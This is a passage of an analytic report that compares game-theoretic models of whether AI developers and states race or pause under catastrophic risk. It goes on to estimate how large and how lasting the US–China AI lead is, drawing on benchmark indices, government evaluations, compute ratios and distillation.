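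Suppose C is 2. At a gap of 0.4 or 0.2, the leader pauses and the follower races. At 0.1, both race. If the states draw level, a joint pause becomes stable again because each has an even chance of winning safely. The preprint describes the temptation to cut corners as strongest when rivals are level or nearly level. But under its formulas, the range of costs that makes a race unavoidable is widest at a gap of about 0.13.

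Less hostility or a larger role for luck also makes a pause easier. At a gap of 0.1 and a cost of 2, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 turns an unavoidable race into a trust problem. Doubling σ to 0.2 instead makes a joint pause the only stable outcome, because racing then improves a state's chances much less.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the harm from a disaster. In his model, the disaster harms both rivals equally whoever causes it, so its size cancels out when each compares being first with being second. Even an enormous shared danger therefore does not slow the race. This assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will go ahead regardless, so waiting makes no one safer. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, a state that pauses removes its own risk, and its rival may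 pause too. Even there, a follower that is 0.1 behind a leader that races will pause only if the harm is above about 13.4. Tan's argument is therefore strongest when a state no longer expects its rival to stop.

### Does a closing gap raise the danger?

The models can be compared on one scale because their choices depend on how bad defeat is relative to disaster. Compared with winning safely itself, a state in the preprint loses W (the winner's advantage) if a rival wins safely and 1 + C if there is a disaster, where C is the harm from losing control. The ratio W/(1 + C) therefore plays the same role as enmity. For example, W = 1 and C = 2 correspond to an enmity of one third, and raising C has the same effect on the choices as lowering enmity.

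| Gap | Risk of disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* | Risk of disaster in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 15% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% if both pause, 15% if both race |

Danger rises in both models as the gap closes from 0.4 to 0.1, but much further in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, a team can give up a little more safety each time its rival does, and the smallest advantage in score decides the race. Level teams therefore keep cutting safety until neither takes any precautions. In the preprint, a state cannot accept more than a 15 per cent risk. To break a joint pause, it has to accept the whole 15 per cent, and even then it may lose through bad luck. A pause can therefore hold between level rivals in the preprint but not in *Racing to the Precipice*.

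Stafford and colleagues measure the gap in levels of knowledge, so their results do not fit in the same table. Only they find that a closing gap can sharply reduce the danger by making a hostile follower safer. This result depends on their assumptions that the follower can finish first by luck while it is still behind, and that the knowledge that lets it catch up also lets it use the technology more safely.

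The second assumption is reasonable if capability and safety depend on the same research. It is weaker if the follower catches up by copying a finished design, because the follower may then learn little about how that design fails. It could match the leader's capability and still be as dangerous as before.

### How a forecast enters

In all three models, neither side can change the gap by working harder, so a belief about how long the lead will last affects the results only indirectly. Other models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and resume as the gap changes.

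*Racing to the Precipice* and the preprint model the race as a single round, so a forecast affects the result only if the formula uses the gap that the rivals expect at the finish. Suppose a leader is 0.4 ahead today but expects to be only 0.1 ahead at the finish. With an enmity of one third, using the expected gap instead of today's raises the risk from zero to 70 per cent under the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*.

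In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the gap can close by chance. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader in the earlier example accepts some risk because the follower would have about an even chance of catching up before the leader mastered the technology if both states waited. If the follower could never advance, the leader would lose nothing by waiting, and the overall risk would fall from 7 per cent to zero. Stafford and colleagues write that actors with a temporary advantage have an incentive to exploit it by taking greater risks.

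The same expectation can make the follower more patient. At an enmity of 0.95, the follower gambles because it has only a 1 per cent chance of advancing in each period. If its chance were 6 per cent while the leader's stayed at 1 per cent, and both states knew this, the follower would do better to wait. The overall risk would then fall from 44 per cent to about 7 per cent.

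## When a leader can slow down and wait

A developer can slow down for a year, watch what its rival does, and speed up again. The economists Fudenberg and Koh published two models in 2026 in which the gap between rivals depends on such decisions. In one, a firm that stops can never restart. In the other, a firm can pause and resume whenever it likes, and a leader may be willing to lose its lead if it expects the follower to slow down too after catching up.

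### A leader that lets its rival draw level

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and gains one unit of capability per year at full speed. A safety line, which represents progress in alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a speed g of less than 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm is above the line. Only the more capable firm affects the hazard, which is the disaster's probability per unit of time, so a follower adds no danger by catching up.

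A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and falls at rate b with its rival's. Because a is larger than b, both firms earn more if they advance together.

The model's pacing strategy works as follows:

1. A firm that is behind always races at full speed.
2. The leader may first run on to a chosen distance above the safety line. It then pauses until either the line or the follower reaches it. If the line arrives first, the leader moves up with it at speed g while the follower closes the rest of the gap.
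3. Once the firms are level, they wait for the safety line if they are slightly above it, and then advance with it together.

The lead is therefore temporary only because the leader slows down. If both went at full speed, the follower would never catch up.

Suppose that a is 0.30, b is 0.20, g is 0.5, and firms discount future profits at a rate r of 0.15 a year. Suppose also that the hazard λ is the same at any distance above the line. Two level firms on the safety line can then expect these total profits, as multiples of the current year's profit:

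joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(a − b)) = 10

joint racing: 1 / (r − (a − b) + λ) = 1 / (0.05 + λ)

Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing if λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b), which is 0.05 a year here.

| Hazard per year | Risk of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26% | 10 | 12.5 | racing, but not permanent pacing |
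| 0.08 | 55% | 10 | 7.7 | either |
| 0.20 | 86% | 10 | 4 | pacing, but not racing at all times |

The two values in each row assume that both firms use the same strategy. Neither firm can ensure this alone, so the last column uses separate conditions. The pacing strategy is an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − g)(a − b), or 0.05. Always racing is an equilibrium if λ is at most (1 − g)a, or 0.15. If λ is between 0.05 and 0.15, both are equilibria.

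The limits differ because a rival's progress reduces the firm's profits. Going at half speed costs a firm 0.15 a year in profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm avoids 0.10 a year of damage from the rival's progress, so the net cost is 0.05. A leader that slows down alone loses the full 0.15. At a hazard of 0.08, slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the rival does the same.

Below a hazard of 0.05, pacing breaks down because a firm that races alone is sure to do at least as well as it would in a joint race. At a hazard of 0.03, the firms race despite a one in four chance of disaster within ten years, because they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else.

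### What the leader expects after it is caught

Consider a leader that is on the safety line and one unit ahead, when the hazard is 0.08. If it moves up with the line, the follower gains half a unit a year and draws level after two years. By the model's formulas, the leader's prospects are:

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| It races and the follower races too | 7.7 |
| It slows down, and both pace once they are level | 8.4 |
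| It slows down, but the follower keeps racing after catching up, so the leader resumes racing | 6.8 |

Whether a leader should slow down depends on what the follower will do two years later. A follower that wants the leader to wait therefore has to convince the leader that the race will end once the two are level.

A larger lead makes waiting less attractive. With these numbers, a leader more than about 1.5 units ahead would rather race forever, because it would have to wait more than three years for the follower while its profits shrank. In models where each side chooses its safety level only once, a large gap usually lets the leader be careful, but here the leader has to give up its lead to stay safe.

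Firms may also be less willing to pause if they start late. If two level firms are more than about 1.1 units above the safety line, the line needs over two years to reach them. Waiting that long at a hazard of 0.08, with no growth in profits, is worth less to them than continuing to race. The hazard persists because, in this model, existing capabilities remain dangerous during a pause.

Faster safety research helps because the line catches up sooner and firms can grow faster while following it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.03, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.08.

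A leader can benefit from running ahead before it pauses only if the hazard grows with distance past the safety line. The first steps past the line are then only slightly dangerous, and their benefits may outweigh the risk. If the hazard is constant, a leader that is going to wait does best to start waiting at once.

Firms can also enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. But the most profitable agreement is not always the safest. At a hazard of 0.08, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that the firms could both earn more than 10 by taking turns at risky development, each holding back during the other's turn. So a regulator who saw two firms cooperating could not conclude from this alone that they were staying within the safety line.

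### Progress that rivals cannot see

A threat to race works less well if cheating stays hidden. An extension of the model therefore assumes that a rival sees a firm's internal improvements only when the firm deploys them, L years later. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. If g is 0.5, a two-year delay allows a hidden lead of one unit.

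The longest delay at which pacing can survive depends strongly on the hazard. With the same profit rates as before, the formulas give:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | none |
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 1 year |
| 0.08 | 3.1 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |

If the hazard is at least 0.15, pacing is possible at any delay. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every delay, so better information makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. The case for outside evaluators who can see a firm's internal models is strongest when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because a few months of secrecy can then determine whether pacing holds.

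The extension assumes that a system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is deployed. If unreleased systems can cause a disaster, secret racing is more dangerous than the extension implies. But the cheating firm would also face that risk earlier, which would give it less reason to cheat.

### Two limits on a race that cannot restart

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer this, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult.

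In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms start at the same point and advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has built, but its profits fall if its rival goes on. It cannot restart, on the assumption that rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. The danger comes only from new development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. The AI companies' pauses of 2026 were temporary, so they fit the other model better, but a company that dismantled a research programme would be closer to this one.

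If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they always stop between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would advance no further.

Neither firm goes beyond the upper limit, because either can end the race there by stopping. Its rival would see this immediately and stop too, since further progress would not be worth the risk even against a competitor that had stopped. The race does not end before the lower limit, because the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

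One of the paper's examples shows how far apart the limits can be. Two firms divide their market according to who is ahead. The table measures the advantage of being ahead as the market share of a firm with a one-unit lead. A firm's potential revenue grows at a rate of 0.3 for each unit of its own technology. The hazard starts at 0.2 and doubles about every 1.7 units.

| Share of a firm one unit ahead | Lower limit | Upper limit | Risk of disaster before the lower limit | Risk before the upper limit |
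|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 88% | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |

When a lead wins no extra customers, the two limits are equal. As a lead becomes more valuable, the upper limit rises, because level rivals have more to gain from getting ahead. The lower limit rises and then falls, because a firm far ahead of its rival soon has almost the whole market and little reason to go further.

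Perfect information therefore prevents an endless race, but it may not prevent a disaster. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for the middle row, both firms go to the upper limit, and they have only about a one in five chance of getting there safely. In the last row, both firms stop below the upper limit, one before the other. The firm that stops first accepts that it will be behind for good.

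### Finding out late that a rival has stopped

Stopping first is riskier if the rival takes time to notice. Until it does, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger of disaster continues.

Suppose that profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own technology and falls at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1 a year, and racing carries a constant hazard of 1, or a 63 per cent chance of disaster each year. Each firm can expect 10 times its current annual profit if both stop immediately, but only 1.2 times if both race forever.

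Even so, racing forever can be an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, because a firm that stopped alone would expect to lose too much before its rival responded. If news arrives sooner on average, the racing eventually stops in every equilibrium of this example, as long as each firm knows that the other is willing to stop.

They may still go too far, because each would rather be the second to stop. Economists call such a contest a war of attrition. If one firm stops, the other can gain a little more ground before it learns of this and stops too. But that gain is small when news travels quickly, and every further moment of joint racing leaves both firms worse off. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, the average distance the firms go beyond the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in the news.

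### A rival that may never stop

A firm may also doubt whether its rival would stop under any circumstances. Call a rival "willing" if it would stop when this serves its interests. Suppose that news takes two years to arrive on average and everything else stays the same. A firm's prospects are then:

| What the firm does | Value if the rival is willing | Value if the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
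| Stops now, at a date when a willing rival stops too | 10 | 0.7 |
| Keeps racing until it hears that the rival has stopped at that date | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Stops first, and a willing rival follows on hearing the news | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Races forever | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The firm loses about 0.4 if it stops beside a rival that never will. Against this, it gains about 4.5 by stopping at an agreed date with a willing rival instead of waiting for confirmation, and about 2.1 by stopping first instead of racing forever. Weighing these figures by their probabilities gives three zones of belief:

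- If each firm thinks there is less than a 9 per cent chance that its rival is willing, neither ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. This happens even if both are in fact willing.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, both firms may stop at once or race forever. A common date can work, but neither firm would stop first if it expected the other to wait for news.
- Above 17 per cent, stopping first can be worthwhile, which limits the chance that two willing firms race forever. At a belief of 50 per cent, that chance is at most about 4 per cent.

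These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in this example. With the milder profit rates from the pacing example (a = 0.30, b = 0.20 and a discount rate of 0.15) and a hazard of 0.4, firms race forever in every equilibrium unless the belief is above about 42 per cent, and there is no middle zone.

Faster news can make matters worse before it makes them better. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, which undermines an agreement to stop on the same day. In the more dangerous example, with a belief of about 8 per cent, both firms can stop together when the average delay is three years. When it is one year, they race forever in every equilibrium. When it is six months, endless racing is no longer certain, but the guaranteed upper limit on its probability is still about 90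 per cent.

A plan for better monitoring should therefore also make waiting for proof less tempting, for example by having firms stop in small steps that each firm can check. The model does not include this option because its firms can stop only once, and permanently.

### Paying for restraint with technology

So far, the follower either races or slows down for its own reasons. The leader could also offer it something, such as technology, in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine such an offer in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

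In the model, two states fund research that sometimes leads to useful discoveries and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches transformative AI, which gives it a lasting benefit and causes its rival a lasting loss.

Under the proposed bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps its latest work and is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The follower receives tested technology without paying for research, and the risk of accidents falls because only one state is experimenting. If either side breaks the agreement, both race.

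In one numerical example, a discovery that only the leader has is worth 0.9 per period to the leader. If both states have it, each gets 0.45. Research costs 1 per period, and each state's research causes expected accident losses of 0.25 to both. The winner of the race gains 1 per period. The table shows who would keep to the bargain when the loser's cost per period is either 4 or 1.

| Gap in discoveries | Follower, if losing costs 4 | Leader, if losing costs 4 | Follower, if losing costs 1 | Leader, if losing costs 1 |
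|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 or more | yes | no | yes | no |

When losing costs 4, a follower gives up only if it is two discoveries behind, because at that point it would rather accept the technology and save the cost of its own research. A follower just one discovery behind still has too good a chance of winning to give up.

The leader's incentives change in the opposite direction. By keeping one discovery to itself, it permanently gains about 0.45 per period. While the resulting race lasts, it loses 0.25 per period to extra accidents and has some chance of being beaten. When the gap is large, that chance is too small to deter it from cheating. Lower stakes make the leader less willing to share, because it has less to fear from losing.

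*The IAEA Solution* concludes that when the rewards of winning are high, a race is avoidable only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. But if ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant follower drops out without any bargain. And if accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share technology however far ahead it is, to keep the follower from experimenting.

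Offering a follower money to stop racing can work less well than offering it technology, although money works in some cases. A follower that accepts money and stops its research falls further behind each year, until it is too weak to resume the race and the leader can stop paying. A follower that foresees this may refuse the bargain at the start. Sharing technology makes the leader's promise credible because the leader gives up the chance to pull further ahead, which keeps the follower close enough to punish a broken promise.

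Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can sometimes hold even when the leader cannot see the follower's research at all. The follower still does better by keeping its word when, for instance, the breakthrough is likely to be far away or accidents would do great harm.

The treaty's history gives their argument some support. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it, and several were close enough to building one that their refusal mattered. The superpowers then added provisions on sharing peaceful nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Today, nine of the roughly 40 states with the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons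 have them.

But countries also held back because they had allies with nuclear weapons. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, because the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and it shared technology with some that never signed. Civilian assistance may also have worked against the treaty's purpose, since some studies find that countries receiving it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The model assumes that both sides know how large the gap is and that the leader can share just enough to keep it constant. A leader that mistakenly shares too much could narrow the gap until the follower prefers to race.

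## How large and how lasting the leads in AI are

Outsiders can give an American and a Chinese AI model the same tests, so they can measure the gap far more directly than American analysts could count Soviet missiles in 1960. Their estimates of the gap in 2026 still range from almost nothing to nine months. Estimates of how long the gap will last are weaker, because they depend on modeling how much computing power and copying contribute to progress.

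### Turning test scores into months

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure a gap in months. The backward gap is the time since the leader's best model was as good as the follower's best is now. The forward gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Published figures usually give the backward gap, because the forward one requires a forecast of each side's chips, talent and methods. But a leader deciding how long it can slow down without losing its lead needs the forward gap.

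Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, its Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Much of that variation comes from the timing of releases, because a backward gap grows by a month every month until the follower releases something better, then drops suddenly. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about 145 in July. No American model in the table had scored that high before o3, so the Chinese lag in July was a little over three months. (Epoch's own minimum is four, so it probably matches models slightly differently.) Chinese scores then stayed near 145 until December, by when the lag behind o3 was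 about seven and a half months.

The scores are uncertain. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 147. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a six-point range equals about five months of progress.

The same data can give two different lags. Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind. At the frontier's long-run average of 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. The four-month figure is presumably shorter because it counts back to the date when a closed model first reached the same score, and the frontier has risen faster than average since then.

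### The American and British government tests

In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI estimated each model's capability by fitting scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then looked for when American models had been as capable as V4 Pro. The closest match was GPT-5, released eight months before V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro would solve it half the time.

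DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a lag of only two months. Some of CAISI's results show how both figures could come from the same model:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |

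V4 Pro looks nearly equal on tests where both models get almost everything right, because such tests leave little room for a gap. Public questions may also have been in a model's training data. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's. But it gave equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity, and different weights would have produced a different estimate of the lag.

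The same problem affects the widely reported claim in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that the gap between the US and China has "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, the index based this on the best American model leading by only 2.7 per cent in March. That is a difference in scores, and it does not show how many months ahead the American model was. CAISI found its eight-month lag only a month later.

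Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading Chinese open-weight models such as V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI placed V4 Pro eight months behind, so two competent government bodies can differ by as much as four months about the same model.

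The American lead looks larger in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites and apps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that this had reset the race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved attacking the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so in about 20.

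UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a gap in months. Their assessment was preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which lowered Chinese models' scores slightly, so some of that gap comes from the new tests.

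### Leads between American companies

American companies overtake each other much faster than Chinese ones catch up with them. In Epoch AI's record of the frontier, Google took first place from OpenAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later. That November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which scored 150. Five days later Google was ahead again with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.

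Some of these changes may not be real. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only two points above OpenAI's earlier o1, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The data show that no company stayed far enough ahead to ignore the others, although it is often unclear which one was ahead on a given day.

### What release dates hide

A company can use a model internally long before selling it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Epoch's calculation uses release dates, which put DeepSeek's V3.2 seven and a half months behind o3. Counting from o3's announcement makes the gap more than eleven months, but that may overstate it, since OpenAI could have improved the model before releasing it.

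ChinaTalk argues that this error favours China, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead. The adjustment is a personal estimate, since no outsider has regular access to unreleased models on both sides. Among American companies, the error could overstate or understate a lead, depending on which company is holding a model back.

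### How long the lead would be without copying

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an estimate that drafting removes about half of the American lead. The estimate rests on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the leading American laboratories' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power. The past relationship between computing power and capability suggests that this advantage alone should put them 13 months ahead. IFP then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.

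These are modelled figures, unlike the lags that Epoch and the two governments measured. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same estimate but also takes it from IFP, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would.

The published numbers fit a simple rule:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio).

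A compute ratio of 16 is four doublings, which gives a lead of 13 months. If the rival had four times as many chips, the ratio would fall to 4, or two doublings, and the lead to 6.5 months. Because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, a leader can give up a lot of compute without losing much time. If the American laboratories used only half of their compute, the rule suggests that their lead would shrink by just over three months.

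The rule is sensitive to which ratio goes into it, and published ratios differ widely.

| What the ratio compares | Ratio | Lead implied by the rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power each country manufactures | 50 | 18 months | 80,000 Hours |
| Leading American and Chinese laboratories, including chips rented abroad | 16 | 13 months | ChinaTalk, from IFP |
| All AI compute in each country | 9 | 10 months | Parrack |
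| One leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart | 3.5 | 6 months | Parrack |

The last two ratios come from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by Forethought. The ratio for manufacturing is so high because China buys, smuggles and rents much of its computing power from abroad. National totals also include chips that are not used for frontier models. The AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses, so a national ratio can differ greatly from the ratio between two projects.

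Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between the estimates of 16 and 3.5, because the United States would need more than four times as many leading laboratories as China. The estimates probably also use different data or compare American companies with different Chinese ones.

A single company trains each model, so the ratio between two companies may be more relevant. A ratio of 3.5 implies a lead of about six months, which is close to the lag that Epoch measures and would leave almost no difference for distillation to explain. The argument for the higher figure is that Chinese companies are known to be copying on a large scale and presumably gain something from it.

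ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag for unreleased models, which changes the estimate of how much time drafting saves. If the real lag is nine months and compute alone implies 13, drafting saves four months, not 6.5. ChinaTalk thinks it saves slightly more than 6.5, because drafting includes more than distillation. If that is right, the lead without drafting would be over 15 months, and chips could not account for all of it.

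### What distillation can and cannot do

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones. A rival that distils another developer's model gains more, because it avoids the expensive stage in which a model learns by trial and error. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for that stage, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

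In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that such training, called distillation, can pass skill from a strong model to a weak one. It is much weaker evidence of how far distillation can improve a large model already near the frontier, which is what IFP needs to know.

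Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in this claim, and China denies that its companies extract capabilities this way. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that a Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. IFP's estimate shows the same proportional increase but starts from a longer lag.

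Copying helps a follower catch up more than it helps the follower take the lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported that he did so because copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly allow ByteDance to surpass it. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

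If Zhang is right, the measured lag understates how long a leader could wait before being overtaken. If American progress stopped completely, then on IFP's figures, Chinese companies that could only copy would soon approach the American level and stall there until their own resources carried them past it, about 13 months after the stop. If they could also use copied models as a base for their own research, they might get ahead after six or seven months. ChinaTalk gives a reason to expect something in between. Even when an American company hides its model's reasoning, customers can see the code the model writes, and Chinese companies can train on that code and then improve the result through their own trial and error.

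ChinaTalk also considers a milder policy, in which American companies keep developing at full speed but hold each model for another six months of safety tests. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer to copy each model, so the true gap might stay the same or grow. But the gap between released models would shrink at first, and anyone relying on public rankings would think China was catching up.

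American companies are making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese resellers that provide access to Claude through foreign servers and, in some cases, sell their customers' conversations as training data.

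If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by six months and the defences against it hold, the lag should grow noticeably during 2027. Early signs of this appeared in November 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that a lag of three to six months might grow to nine. But the United States also restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies that autumn, so a longer lag would not show whether the defences or the restrictions had caused it.

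### Chips, electricity and efficiency

80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits, and smugglers bring in others. The largest source is rented time in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model there, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

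Enforcement can reduce this supply. After Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed its next releases after the American curbs on rented chips. If such measures doubled the compute ratio, the American lead would grow by about three months, according to the rule fitted to IFP's numbers. Relaxing them would shorten the lead by a similar amount.

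China's own chips could end the lead more permanently, but probably not soon. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. China cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026.

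China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some forecasts that it will pull ahead are based on this. Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and that power is of little use for AI without chips. Cheap electricity lets China run less efficient chips at a tolerable cost. That advantage could matter more in the 2030s if Chinese factories solve their memory problem.

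Better methods can partly make up for having fewer chips. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to discover such methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments. New methods also spread in both directions. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, from limited public information within seven months of its release. Knowing that something works encourages others to attempt it, as happened with the first atomic bomb.

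### When AI speeds up AI research

The American advantage in compute may become more valuable as AI systems take over research. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is smaller than 3.5 times because many research tasks have to wait for others to finish. At that rate, the leader's advantage would grow each year by almost eleven months of the follower's progress.

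This result comes from a model, and the measured lags do not yet show such a pattern. American companies have had more compute throughout, yet Chinese models have not fallen steadily further behind since 2023. The frontier has also risen in a straight line on Epoch's index since September 2024. Perhaps AI has only recently become good enough at research to make a difference, or perhaps copying has cancelled out the leader's extra speed.

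Copying could weaken the effect in the future too. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese companies have copied most in coding, where they are also closest to the American frontier, and most AI research is software work. If a copied coding model made the follower's research 1.5 times as fast, the leader would be only about 1.27 times as fast as the follower, and its lead would grow by about three months a year instead of eleven.

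A company could stop rivals from distilling its best research model by keeping the model for internal use. Its lead would then be more likely to widen, and outsiders would find it harder to measure. The lead would also depend heavily on security, because anyone who stole the model's weights would gain the tool that was widening it. Parrack warns that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

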